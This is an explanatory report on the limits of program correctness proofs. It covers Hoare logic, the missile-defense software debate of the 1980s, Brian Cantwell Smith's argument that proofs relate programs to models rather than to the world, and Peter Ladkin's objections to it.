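# The Limits of Program Correctness Proofs: Brian Cantwell Smith, Missile Defense and the Verification Controversy

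## What a correctness proof shows, and where the technique stood in 1985

Program verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a computer program meets a formal statement of what it should do. It developed in the 1960s, with a couple of forerunners in the 1940s, as an alternative to the usual practice of running a program on examples and fixing whatever goes wrong. In the 1980s, people began to dispute openly what such proofs were worth. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that they relate a program to a model of the world, not to the world itself. He was thinking in particular of the computer-run defense against nuclear missiles that the United States was then planning. Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer claimed that nobody can verify a running program at all. To judge either argument, one needs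 to know what people do when they prove a program correct, which a program of a few lines is enough to show.

### Programs, specifications and proofs

In this report, a program is the text of the instructions a computer carries out. A running program is the execution of that text on a physical machine, which, unlike the text, uses electricity and can make the machine overheat.

A specification states formally what a program must achieve, but not how. Smith illustrates the difference with a milk delivery route. The specification might ask for one delivery to each store and the shortest possible drive. The program has to give the directions: drive so many blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocer's on the corner, and so on. Finding a route that satisfies the one-line specification can take a great deal of work.

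A correctness proof connects two texts, the program and the specification. By Smith's definition, it establishes that any system that obeys the program also satisfies the specification. The proof does not show what a machine will do if it fails to obey the program, for example because a chip has burnt out.

Proof is attractive because it covers every case at once. Testing covers only the cases tried, and a program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 18 billion billion of them. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of the subject, compared debugging by examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers. In his note *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), he called the practice "a mathematical disgrace".

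### Hoare's notation

In 1969 the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a compact way of writing down what one wants to prove about a piece of program. He wrote it P{Q}R. The form now in general use, which Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, sets beside the original, moves the braces and changes the letters:

{P} C {Q}

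C is a command, which can be any piece of a program. P and Q are assertions, statements about the values of the program's variables. The whole expression, known as a Hoare triple, means that if P (the precondition) is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q (the postcondition) is true afterward. A triple can therefore be true of a program that runs forever.

Four rules suffice for simple programs.

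- Assignment: the command x := e gives the variable x the value of the expression e. For Q to be true afterwards, Q with e in place of x must be true beforehand. So {x + 1 ≤ 10} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}.
- Sequence: from {P} C1 {M} and {M} C2 {Q}, infer {P} C1; C2 {Q}.
- Consequence: one may replace a precondition by anything that implies it, and a postcondition by anything it implies.
- Loop: the command "while B do C" tests the condition B, executes C if B is true, tests again, and stops as soon as B is false. From {I and B} C {I}, infer {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

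The assertion I in the loop rule is the loop invariant. It must be true when the loop begins, and each pass must leave it true. It is therefore still true after any number of passes, so the proof does not depend on how many there are. Most of the thought in such a proof goes into finding the invariant, and the remaining work is almost routine.

### Dividing by repeated subtraction

Hoare's own example divides one whole number by another by subtracting over and over. Given x and y, the program finds the quotient q and the remainder r:

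```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;
    q := q + 1
```

The specification's precondition is that x is not negative and y is greater than 0. Its postcondition is that x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which is what quotient and remainder mean in school arithmetic. With x = 17 and y = 5, the program runs as follows.

| Point in the run | q | r | q·y + r | Is y ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 | yes |
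| After one pass | 1 | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | yes |
| After two passes | 2 | 7 | 10 + 7 = 17 | yes |
| After three passes | 3 | 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 | no, stop |

The answer is 3 remainder 2. Although q and r change on every pass, q·y + r stays at 17, which suggests the invariant that x = q·y + r and r is not negative.

The proof has to show that the invariant is true when the loop begins. At that point r equals x and q equals 0, so the equation becomes x = 0·y + x, which is true for any y. The precondition rules out a negative x, so r is not negative either.

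Next, one pass through the loop must preserve it. Suppose that x = q·y + r and that y ≤ r, since otherwise the loop would have stopped. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, so by the assignment rule we must check that x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y). The right-hand side expands to q·y + y + r − y, which simplifies to q·y + r, and this equals x by assumption. The new remainder r − y is not negative, because y ≤ r.

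By the loop rule, the invariant still holds when the loop stops, and y ≤ r is false. So x = q·y + r, r is not negative, and r < y, which is the postcondition.

The proof so far has not used the precondition y > 0, which is there to ensure that the program terminates. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and the invariant keeps r from going below 0, so there can be at most x passes. If y were 0, each pass would subtract nothing and the loop would never end. Hoare proved the theorem without any condition on y. It is true even for y = 0, but only because a triple describes only runs that finish, and here none does. He noted that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates. Robert Floyd, an American computer scientist who had used the same example two years earlier, did require a positive divisor. Floyd's flowchart, as Leroy reproduces it, also carries at each point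 a quantity built from x − q that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever.

A proof can expose a mistake that a test misses. Suppose the programmer had written "while y < r" instead of "while y ≤ r". Dividing 17 by 5 would still give the right answer, so that test would not reveal the mistake. The proof would fail at its last step, because the loop ends when y < r is false, which guarantees only r ≤ y, and the specification requires r < y. These conditions differ only when r = y, which shows where the program fails. Given 10 and 5, for example, it stops with quotient 1 and remainder 5.

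### What the proof takes for granted

The argument above contains nothing about computers, so anyone who relies on it when a real machine does the dividing is also relying on several other things.

Hoare's division proof treats x, q and r as mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but every machine has a largest integer it can hold. What happens beyond that limit depends on the machine. Hoare imagined a tiny computer with only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and considered the sum 2 + 3. If the machine halts on overflow, there is no answer. If it stays at its maximum, the answer is 3, and if it wraps around to zero, the answer is 1. He listed nine axioms, such as x + y = y + x, that hold for non-negative numbers under all three arrangements and for the unbounded set of integers too. His proof uses only those nine. The program is safe because q and r never exceed x, so a machine that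 can hold the inputs can hold every value the program computes from them. A proof that relied on x + 1 being greater than x would not carry over to these machines.

The proof also doesn't show that the program will finish in a reasonable time. The termination argument shows that it stops after at most x passes. If x is a billion billion and y is 1, the program will make all x passes, which would take more than thirty years at a billion passes a second.

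The program's behavior also depends on the compiler, which translates the text into instructions the machine can execute. If the compiler mistranslates the loop, or the subtraction circuit has a design fault, the proof still holds for the text but not for what the machine does. Hoare made his claims on the condition that the implementation of the language conforms to the axioms. He hoped that people would in time prove compilers and circuits correct as well, leaving a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

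Twenty years later McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, gave a longer list of what can still go wrong. The machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe the machine, and the compiler or the program that checks the proof may contain errors. Everything a proof relies on in this way is part of its trusted base.

The last item on McCarthy's list is a different kind of problem, which is that the specification may not describe what the person who ordered the program wanted. This can happen even with something as familiar as division. If the specification omits the clause r < y, the two commands r := x and q := 0, with no loop, satisfy it for every input. This program has a valid correctness proof, yet it gives 17 divided by 5 as 0 remainder 17.

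### From Turing to Hoare

The idea is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. In June 1949 Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge, *Checking a Large Routine*, whose text Leroy reproduces. Turing used the example of checking a long addition. A checker who has only the numbers and the final total must check the whole sum at once, because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also writes down each column's total, the checker can take the columns one at a time. Turing suggested that a programmer should likewise write down assertions about the states the machine can reach, so that a checker can verify them separately. To show that the program terminates, the programmer should also supply a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops.

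His founding example was a routine that computed the factorial of n (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only addition. He set out to check that the machine stops with the factorial of n in a certain line of its store, provided that the factorial is less than 2 to the power 40. He remarked in passing that he had ignored this condition, so he knew that he was assuming unbounded integers. The limit is about 1.1 trillion, so the routine would have worked up to n = 14 and failed at 15.

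John von Neumann proved a small program correct by much the same method, according to McCarthy, who adds that neither man's proof was published until long after its author's death. Later researchers therefore had to start again. From 1961, McCarthy published work on proofs about recursive programs, which are programs that call themselves. He expected proofs to be too long and dull for people to verify by hand, so he already wanted programmers to debug a proof that a computer could check instead of testing the program on cases. In 1966 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described an informal technique he called general snapshots.

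Floyd's paper, a year later, gave the method its general form. Floyd attached an assertion to each arrow of a flowchart and stated, for each kind of command, the condition that the assertions before and after it must meet. He credited the method of proof itself to ideas of Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn, but he thought it was new to propose that such rules could define what a programming language means, independently of any machine. He also saw that the work might be partly automated. A programmer would mark the entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would try to fill in the rest.

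Hoare applied Floyd's method to program texts instead of flowcharts, and acknowledged the debt. He was interested in axioms as a way to leave details open. Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that he had Euclid in mind and wanted axioms strong enough for programmers to write correct programs from them, yet weak enough to fit the very different machines of the day. This is why he took such care over overflow. If a proof depended on how one kind of machine handled overflow, the programmer was to state that as a precondition of using the program.

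Hoare's paper became famous for a sentence that calls programming "an exact science" because deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all its properties and all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". People who quoted the sentence later tended to leave out "in any given environment". In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise explained the quarrel over Fetzer's article to mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He traced the quarrel to Hoare's sentence, which he printed without the phrase and without marking the omission.

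The four words make the claim conditional. The consequences of running a program follow from its text together with a description of the environment. Without those words, the sentence would cover everything that happens because someone ran the program, and it would be plainly false, since the text x := x + 1 doesn't show what a particular machine does when x is already at its maximum. It is not clear how much Hoare meant to include in the environment. Elsewhere in the paper he mentions "environment enquiries" as a help in writing programs that do not depend on one machine, so he was probably thinking of compilers and computers, not the world beyond them.

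Hoare wrote that proving programs correct would be hard even for very good programmers and might work only for quite simple designs. His rules did not yet cover input and output, files, subroutines, recursion or parallel execution, among other things. He still recommended the effort because some programming errors could have intolerable consequences, and his examples ranged from a lost spacecraft to a world war.

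### The program that was to stop the missiles

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan challenged scientists and engineers to make nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete. The challenge led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. By 1984 several studies had begun to show how much its success would depend on software, according to the master's thesis *Framework for understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' software debates*. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of the US Congress, described the plans a few years later in *SDI* (1988). Space-based interceptors would strike Soviet missiles as they climbed and as they released their warheads, and ground-based rockets would attack the warheads before they re-entered the atmosphere. Beam weapons might follow later. Battle management was the job of making all this act as one system. Its software had to coordinate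 the sensors and weapons and link them with military commanders, according to *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that defended the project. An Analytic Sciences Corporation report on measuring the quality of such software listed detecting, identifying and tracking objects, communicating, and assessing among the software's major functions.

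Citing a Defense Department study of battle management from February 1984, Smith estimates that the whole missile defense system would need at least 10,000,000 lines of code. He compares this with the state of verification in 1985, when researchers had moved beyond sorting lists and simple arithmetic and had reported proofs for some small operating systems and compilers, but could verify only programs of up to several hundred lines. If 500 lines is taken as typical, the planned software was at least 20,000 times as long.

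Smith himself warns that length is a poor measure of a program's complexity, and the ratio compares single programs with a system that its builders would surely have divided into parts. Hoare had pointed out that a proof about a subroutine can be reused as a step in the proof of any program that uses it, so the proof of a large program can follow the program's structure. In principle, then, people could prove a long program correct piece by piece. But nobody had done this at anything like the scale of missile defense, and a battle management program would consist largely of input, output and parallel execution, which Hoare had left for others to work out.

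There was still good reason to want proofs for missile defense software, because it would be hard to test realistically. No trial could reproduce a full-scale Soviet attack. The Office of Technology Assessment expected this difficulty to make dependable software for an advanced missile defense a formidable challenge. By Smith's account, the Defense Department had already spent many millions of dollars on program verification over the previous ten years.

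## Smith's argument that proofs relate programs to models, not to the world

Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for doctors at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, part of the fifth congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, held in Budapest from June 28 to July 1, 1985. More than 800 doctors from 40 nations attended the congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don't Trust Soviets, Hungarian Warns*. The organization had held a world congress every year since 1981, according to the Nobel Foundation's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986), and it won the Nobel Peace Prize a few months after the Budapest meeting.

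Smith asked the doctors to suppose that people could prove the correctness of the programs behind a launch-on-warning system, which fires missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. He said this would not rule out a catastrophic accident, because you can't be sure that a program proved correct will do what you intend.

At the time, Smith worked in the Intelligent Systems Laboratory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). He was also an adjunct professor of philosophy at Stanford and a founder of its Center for the Study of Language and Information, according to the University of Toronto, where he later held a chair. The paper also lists his affiliation with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, of which he was the first president.

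That group began in October 1981 as a discussion on PARC's message system, according to the guide to its archive, Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025). Its members modeled themselves on an American doctors' group, according to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020). They thought the doctors had shown how a profession could use its own expertise to oppose nuclear war. The computer professionals debated whether to object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Their early arguments were mostly technical, as is Smith's paper until he turns to responsibility near the end.

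Smith had tried out much of the argument on a programming class a year earlier. His notes for that session, Xerox PARC's *Lecture Notes #13 Semantics, Mind, and Failure* (1984), contain some distinctions that he left out of the paper and that help clarify points it covers only briefly.

### Four difficulties that Smith set aside

Smith wanted to argue from models alone. Before he did so, he mentioned several other obstacles that he thought equally important.

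Complexity is one problem, since methods that work on a few hundred lines may not work on a far larger program. Smith compares the difference in scale to the difference between settling a quarrel between two people and settling the politics of the Middle East. He also cites a December 1984 estimate by a Defense Science Board task force that successful military applications would need computer systems a billion times as powerful as the research systems of the day, counting both speed and the amount of information to process.

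People are another obstacle, because little of their behavior can be specified formally. Designers can prove more about a system that leaves people out, but then nobody can step in when it goes wrong. Letting people override the system reduces what can be proved, and they may do the wrong thing, as Smith says the operators did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Designers usually respond by specifying what the system does given what its operators do. Smith objects that this pushes them toward describing only what happens inside the machine. They end up proving that it will raise the voltage on a certain line by three volts, when everyone wants to know whether it will launch a missile only if the attack is real.

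A system can also work at one level and fail at another. A hospital's beams may hold while its operating room door is too narrow for a bed, or the whole building may be sound but stand in a forest where no patient can reach it. Likewise, a computer with flawless chips may execute a program that does the wrong thing. Fault-tolerant computers cope well with broken hardware, but this doesn't improve the software they run. Smith adds that nobody knows what all the relevant levels are.

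Finally, it is unclear whose intention a correct system should carry out. Suppose the people want peace. The president thinks this requires a strong defense, the Defense Department thinks a strong defense requires nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar signals. A computer company must handle six kinds of radar pattern, its engineers must build amplifiers, and a technician must write a program that distinguishes two volts from four on a particular wire. The program may do what the technician intended without helping to bring about peace.

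Smith calls the limits on what people can prove about programs inherent, so his main argument is meant to hold even if better tools one day overcome the problem of size.

### The argument from models

Smith does not number his premises, but the text contains five, roughly in this order.

1. Computers work by manipulating representations. Every designer has some model in mind, even the designer of a toaster, but only the designer of a computer system writes a description of the model into the machine, as rules or formulas. The machine then works on those.
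2. Representations presuppose a model. To write a program that administers a drug, one might treat the rate of absorption as proportional to the patient's weight, or to body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. Whichever the designer chooses, the program can respond only to differences between patients that the model includes.
3. Models leave things out. The drug model ignores the patient's taste in music, and a hospital blueprint shows the beams but not the proteins in the wood. Smith does not regard this as a defect. Someone who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed by detail to act at all.
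4. Action takes place in the whole world. The drug enters the patient's body, not the designer's description of it, and whatever the description left out can affect the result. Smith reminds his audience that we plug computers in, and that they land real planes.
5. Model theory, the branch of logic from which program verification takes its techniques, relates descriptions and programs to models. It does not relate models to the world.

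A correctness proof uses only the techniques of model theory, so it can show at most that the program behaves properly in terms of the model, not that the system will do what people want in the world.

Smith uses traffic lights as a simple example. Metal detectors under the road sense waiting vehicles, and the controller times the lights using an estimate of how long a vehicle takes to cross. Suppose a specification requires that a waiting vehicle get a green light within a minute, and that the cross traffic stay at red until the vehicle has had time to cross. Someone could prove that a program meets both requirements. But a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detector, so its rider may wait indefinitely. Smith also once saw the cross traffic get a green light when a tractor was only halfway through an intersection. The proof still holds in both cases, because "vehicle" in the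 specification stands for something that triggers the detector and crosses at the expected speed.

These premises don't imply that every system will fail. The traffic model also ignores the color of cars and the temperament of taxi drivers, but the lights still work. Smith accepts that all models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways, and that this causes trouble only when the mismatch is "crucial and relevant". His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody has a general way to tell beforehand which omissions will matter. It also depends on the claim that every computer system rests on a model that simplifies. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin later denied this in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), arguing that some abstractions are exact.

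### The diagram and its missing theory

Smith draws a diagram with a box for the computer on the left, the world on the right and a model between them. The box could equally stand for a program, a description or a thought. He compares the model to a pair of glasses through which the computer looks at the world. Model theory studies the relation between the left-hand box and the model, but Smith says there is no theory of the relation between the model and the world.

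The diagram puts the program and the machine that executes it into one box. In the 1984 Xerox PARC notes, Smith had kept them apart and had given the running program and the world a model each. A running program depends on physical parts, so if a transistor breaks, the program may malfunction, but the model of it will not change. Similarly, if rain washes away a highway, a model of the highway stays the same and becomes false. A programmer who looks only at the program and the model will see nothing wrong.

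According to the notes, the gap is easy to overlook because when a program is about mathematical objects, the model of the running program, the model of the world and the world itself are all the same thing. Most early examples of verification involved programs of this kind. The division program in Hoare's paper, for example, is about whole numbers, which have no features outside arithmetic that could invalidate the proof. The gap appears when somebody uses the program for something outside mathematics, such as sharing 17 tablets among 5 patients. The proof guarantees an answer of 3 tablets each with 2 left over, but it doesn't guarantee that the patients need equal doses.

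Smith gives a partly historical explanation for the lack of a theory of how models relate to the world. Logicians developed most of today's formal techniques in the first half of the twentieth century for mathematics and physics. The relation between model and world causes little difficulty in mathematics. In physics, people have argued about it for centuries, and formal techniques have not settled whether a given model is adequate. There is also little agreement about what such a theory would look like or whether it could be formal.

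Smith later called for a general theory of correspondence in *The Correspondence Continuum* (1987). According to the abstract, which the University at Buffalo reproduces, the theory would cover everything from the symbols in a program, through data types and abstract models, to the situation in the real world. This was a research program, so it did not yet give engineers a way to check a model.

### Specifications that miss the intention

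A valid proof does not rule out two kinds of error. The specification may not express what people want, or it may express what they want in terms of a model that is wrong about the world in some way that matters. The first error can occur even in pure arithmetic, where the model causes no trouble, and Smith illustrates it with a factoring program.

Smith's first specification for a factoring program is that, given a number C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A program that tries pairs of numbers until one works will satisfy this, and the programmer can prove it. But if the search begins with A = 1, the program will always answer 1 and C, such as 1 and 14 when given 14, so it is useless even though the proof is valid.

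The programmer wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself, but forgot to write that down. Smith's second version adds that A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1. This also excludes 14, since the other factor would have to be 1. But a program can still return −1 and −14, whose product is also 14.

Smith stops there and leaves the rest to the reader. An obvious third version requires both factors to be greater than 1. If "number" means whole number, the only possible answer for 14 is now 2 and 7, in one order or the other. (None of the versions actually states that the numbers must be whole, and 4 × 3.5 is also 14.)

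No program can meet the third version when given 7, because both factors would have to be whole numbers greater than 1, and 7 is prime. The same is true of every other prime. The second version could be met for 7 with −1 and −7, through the same loophole that allowed useless answers for 14.

| Specification, for whole numbers | A permitted answer for 14 | A permitted answer for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A × B = C | 1 and 14 | 1 and 7 |
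| A × B = C, A ≠ 1, B ≠ 1 | −1 and −14 | −1 and −7 |
| A × B = C, A > 1, B > 1 | 2 and 7 | none |

A proof may not reveal what is wrong with the first two versions, since a suitable program can be proved correct without anything in the proof arousing suspicion. With the third version, it depends on what the programmer tries to prove. A program that keeps searching for factors of 7 never finishes, so its Hoare triple is true, as it was for division by 0. An attempt to prove that the program terminates would fail, and the reason for the failure would lead the programmer to the primes. The programmer could then restrict the input to numbers that have suitable factors, or add a clause that lets the program report that there are none. An attempted proof can therefore expose a specification that requires something impossible, but is much less likely to expose one that requires too little.

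The Xerox PARC notes contain what looks like an accidental example. To show his class what a specification is, Smith gives one for square roots: if X is the square root of Y, then Y × Y = X. The letters in the equation are swapped; it should be X × X = Y. A program that squares its input would satisfy Smith's specification, and this would be easy to prove, but given 9 the program would return 81 instead of 3.

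### Relative consistency

If an attempt at a proof fails, Smith points out, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. Specifications for real systems are long formal documents with mistakes of their own. In practice people almost always have to adjust both texts before they agree. The finished proof then shows that two formal descriptions, which share the same model, are compatible. Smith calls this relative consistency. He wanted computer scientists to use that name and give up the word "correctness", which he considered "somewhere between misleading and immoral" in this context. (Logicians use "relative consistency" differently, for a proof that one theory is free of contradiction if another is.)

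Smith's word "compatible" is too weak for what a proof establishes. The statements that a number is even and that it is greater than 10 are compatible, since 12 satisfies both, but neither follows from the other. By Smith's own definition, a correctness proof shows that meeting the specification follows from obeying the program. His main point still stands, because this stronger relation also holds only between two texts. Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, later made much the same point in a column that egdaylight quotes, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

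Smith still wanted people to write proofs. He calls verification an important new technology, and mentions that General Electric hoped to use it on the programs in its washing machines, where one serious bug could wipe out the profit. He values proofs mainly because they force people to state their model explicitly. Many simple bugs come from being vague about the model, and people often find them while trying to write a proof, even though the proof does not identify them.

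He counts the answer of 1 and 14 among these bugs. But in his own story, the programmer completes the proof without noticing the mistake and discovers it only by running the program on an example. The benefit he describes is real, but it depends on someone asking what the specification permits, which the rules of proof don't require.

### A contract for a refrigerator

In the factoring example, the programmer could repair the specification with the same vocabulary of numbers and multiplication. That kind of repair would not have helped in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. The designers knew they wanted a warning of missiles and nothing else, but their model did not allow for radar echoes from the moon. A specification in terms of that model would have had the same omission as the program, so Smith saw no reason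 to think that a proof would have revealed the problem.

Smith thinks the designers were not simply careless, because the task is much harder than it looks. He asks his audience to imagine ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier, under a contract so precise that they would be happy with anything that met it. A first draft might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, power consumption of no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic meter.

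A cold plastic bag could meet these terms. So could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, makes a terrible noise, or shoots projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The buyer can add a clause to rule out each of these, but only after thinking of it, and Smith believes nobody can write down everything they want from even an ordinary appliance.

The contract also excludes good refrigerators. If a customer runs a toaster inside one, the temperature will rise above 6 degrees. The refrigerator will also miss its target if somebody unplugs it, turns it upside down, spins it at 10,000 revolutions per minute or takes it into space. Smith had added two more cases in the Xerox PARC notes, a chemical soup that gives off heat and a microwave oven large enough to hold the refrigerator. We would blame the customer in all these cases, but the contract doesn't describe proper use.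 To describe it, the buyer would have to model the kitchen and the people in it as well as the appliance.

The example illustrates both of Smith's gaps. The cold plastic bag meets the specification but not the buyer's intention. With the toaster, the intention is clear enough, but the contract depends on unstated conditions in the kitchen that may not be met. Contracts still work because buyers and suppliers read them with common sense. Smith says the computer programs of 1985 had none.

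Smith thinks some subjects are easier to model than others. He borrows the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas whose relevant objects and relations are clear beforehand. His examples are blood infections, warehouse inventories and the flight paths of arriving planes. Conflict negotiations and teaching are much less systematic. Telephone companies can model their lines and connections, and even the statistics of telephone use, but not what people say on the telephone. Smith does not place missile defense on this scale. Its physics belongs near the systematic end, but it also faces an adversary with every reason to surprise the designers, and Smith puts any situation that involves intentional human action at the other end.

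### Simulation and experience

A missile defense would have to be tested by simulation, which Smith argues cannot check the relation between model and world any more than a proof can. A simulation tests only the left-hand side of his diagram, the relation between program and model. For example, engineers might test a warning system by feeding it artificial radar echoes. If nobody thought of the moon when designing the system, nobody is likely to include it in the simulation, and the system will pass.

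Thompson makes the same point in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article he wrote in the 1980s with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility. A simulation is based on the same specification as the system, so it also omits whatever the specification left out.

Smith's argument about simulation is most convincing when the same people, or people with the same assumptions, produce both the system and the simulation. A second team might happen to include the moon in its simulation, and the disagreement between the two models could then expose the mistake. Engineers could also play back recordings from a working radar, which would contain the moon's echo whether or not anyone had thought of it. The test would then include data from the world, which Smith says a simulation lacks. Neither method was likely to help much with a full-scale nuclear attack, because there are no recordings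 of one and two teams might well make the same guesses about it.

Experience normally reveals the errors in a model. Smith describes an industrial robot that builds a three-dimensional representation of a wheel on a conveyor belt and then reaches for the wheel. Cameras or force sensors show whether the claws have closed on it, and so whether the representation was good enough. Learning this way requires adequate senses, some capacity to revise the model, and the ability to survive small mistakes.

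According to Smith, people also trust most programs because they have worked fairly well for a long time where they are used, not because somebody has proved them correct. A proof is "at best added insurance". Thompson gives the example of a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the total used and bills for the rest. If the customer has used nothing more, the program follows its rule exactly and sends a bill for £0.00. The customer complains, someone corrects the rule, and no great harm results. Thompson concludes that automatic decisions are foolhardy when the situation is both too complex to describe exhaustively and one in which a mistake leaves no chance to correct the system afterward. Launch on warning meets both conditions, and so would the software for missile defense, which Smith hoped would never face its real test.

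### Why we ask people to be reliable

People also act on partial models, but Smith observes that we do not expect people to be correct in the sense that we expect programs to be. He imagines a family sending a soldier off to war with the instruction to obey his commander. If the soldier follows an order to murder women and children, a court-martial may punish him. We know that instructions are incomplete and that the assumptions behind them sometimes fail, and we rely on the soldier's judgment when they do.

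Smith applies the word "correct" to particular actions in particular circumstances, and "reliable" to people with the experience and judgment to act correctly most of the time. A system that has to operate in situations its designers did not foresee needs something similar, which a proof of its program cannot provide.

Smith argues that people can be responsible without knowing what responsibility consists of, so they have no description of it from which to write a program. He does not claim that building judgment and responsibility into a computer is impossible in principle, but he judged the artificial intelligence of 1985 to be nowhere near even human levels of responsibility. He returned to the subject of judgment in a 2019 book on artificial intelligence, according to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*.

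Even a responsible computer would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do. Smith thinks engineering cannot change this, because a model has to leave things out to be useful. His argument is therefore a reason to distrust any arrangement that works only if no person or computer in it makes a mistake, rather than a general reason to prefer people to machines.

### Slower weapons

Smith argues that reasoning of any sort relies on partial models, so he does not simply recommend putting people back in charge. He writes that we should be uneasy about a plan to let a computer decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe, and also about a plan to give a person the same few seconds. Neither would have time to find out what the model had missed. He suggests that negotiators look for ways to use treaties to slow weapons systems down.

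In the Xerox PARC notes, Smith mentions the American Pershing II missile, which could already reach Moscow in six minutes, and the automatic launch-on-warning systems with which the Soviet Union was supposed to respond. The targeted country cannot lengthen those six minutes by improving its software. The other side would have to agree, by treaty, to change or move its missiles.

More time would let people bring in facts that are not in the model, though it would not improve the model itself. The officers did this in 1960 when they judged a Soviet attack unlikely and held back. Smith offers slower weapons as one possible strategy, and he does not say how slow they would have to be or which weapons a treaty should cover.

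The congress itself chose a different measure in IPPNW's *Budapest Declaration* (1985), which the organization's council ratified unanimously on July 1. The declaration called for an immediate moratorium on all nuclear explosions until governments signed a comprehensive test ban. The physicians argued that a ban would not depend on trust, since seismic instruments could detect underground explosions as small as one kiloton, and that it would impede the development of new warheads, including those meant to power weapons in space. A ban would not have changed the flight time of existing missiles or the time available to decide how to respond to them.

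## Objections to Smith, and specifications that state their assumptions about the world

Ladkin agrees with Smith that a program with a correctness proof may still not do what people intend, and says that almost everybody in software engineering accepts this, including those who work on verification. He disputes Smith's explanation, that every computer system rests on a model that simplifies the world, and the sweeping conclusion Smith draws from it.

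Ladkin reserves the word "model" for stand-ins and approximations. A tenth-scale airplane in a wind tunnel is a stand-in, which has the shape of the real airplane but not its size or materials. His example of an approximation comes from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who analyzed causes by supposing that the world consists of n independent facts, each either true or false. Von Wright himself called this picture a fiction. Such a world has 2ⁿ possible states and, over m steps of time, 2ᵐⁿ possible histories.

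Ladkin says that if any description counts as a model, the claim that designers always start from a model is true but uninteresting. Smith's argument that proofs never apply to the world itself works only if designers always use stand-ins or approximations.

### Sentences about the world itself

Ladkin looks for such a model in the ordinary steps of building a system and does not find one. The designers write down a requirement, which he treats as a sentence of logic with a blank for the system they will build. Once they have built the system, the completed sentence is either true or false, but it does not stand in for anything the way a model airplane does.

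Logicians call the mathematical structures in which a sentence is true its models. But most sentences have many models, and a bank's specification should, since nobody can predict which customers will make which transactions in which order. So Ladkin asks which structure could be the model Smith has in mind. He also thinks we can do without models. Model theory restricts "for all x" to a chosen collection, such as the positive whole numbers. If we instead take it to cover everything there is, the sentence is simply true or false.

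In Smith's traffic light example, the specification "every waiting vehicle gets a green light within a minute" can be read as being about all the vehicles on the actual road, including bicycles. It is then false if a cyclist is still waiting after a minute, so Ladkin is right that a specification can be about the world. But nobody could prove this specification from the text of the controller's program alone. The proof would also need the premise that every vehicle triggers the detector, and bicycles make that premise false. Ladkin's reading removes the model, but the gap that worried Smith remains, because the proof relies on a false premise about the world.

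### Berkeley against Locke

Ladkin's second objection borrows from an old dispute about perception. On a common reading of John Locke, we perceive only the ideas that objects cause in our minds. George Berkeley replied that we could then never tell whether an idea resembled its object, because we would have no access to the object itself for comparison.

Ladkin applies the same reasoning to models. If designers had access only to their models, they could not judge how well a model fits, or even tell that the object in the wind tunnel is a model of an airplane rather than of something else. Since they can do both, they must have some access to the airplane itself, and nothing rules out that they could sometimes describe it directly in the specification. He adds that a general theory of how models relate to the world, which Smith wanted, would make models unnecessary, because one could combine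 the relation between specification and model with the relation between model and world to relate the specification directly to the world.

This would refute the view that designers can never get past their models, but Smith probably did not hold that view. His industrial robot tests whether its representation of the wheel was good enough by closing its claws. Smith claims that we have no theory of the relation between model and world, which Ladkin notes is weaker than claiming we cannot have one. Ladkin thinks Smith needs the stronger claim. He probably does need it for a conclusion about every possible system, but his warning to the doctors requires only that designers cannot list beforehand everything that will matter. The designers of the radar in Greenland could observe the moon as well as anyone else, but they didn't think of it.

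### Leaving something out

Smith had also written that every act of conceptualization does "a certain amount of violence to its subject matter". Ladkin finds no argument for this claim. If he says his jacket is red, he leaves out its size and pockets, but the statement is no less true. Even a theory that is strictly false can be exact within limits. Einstein's physics corrects Euclid's geometry, but the corrections are too small to affect measurements of a square-meter surface to three significant digits.

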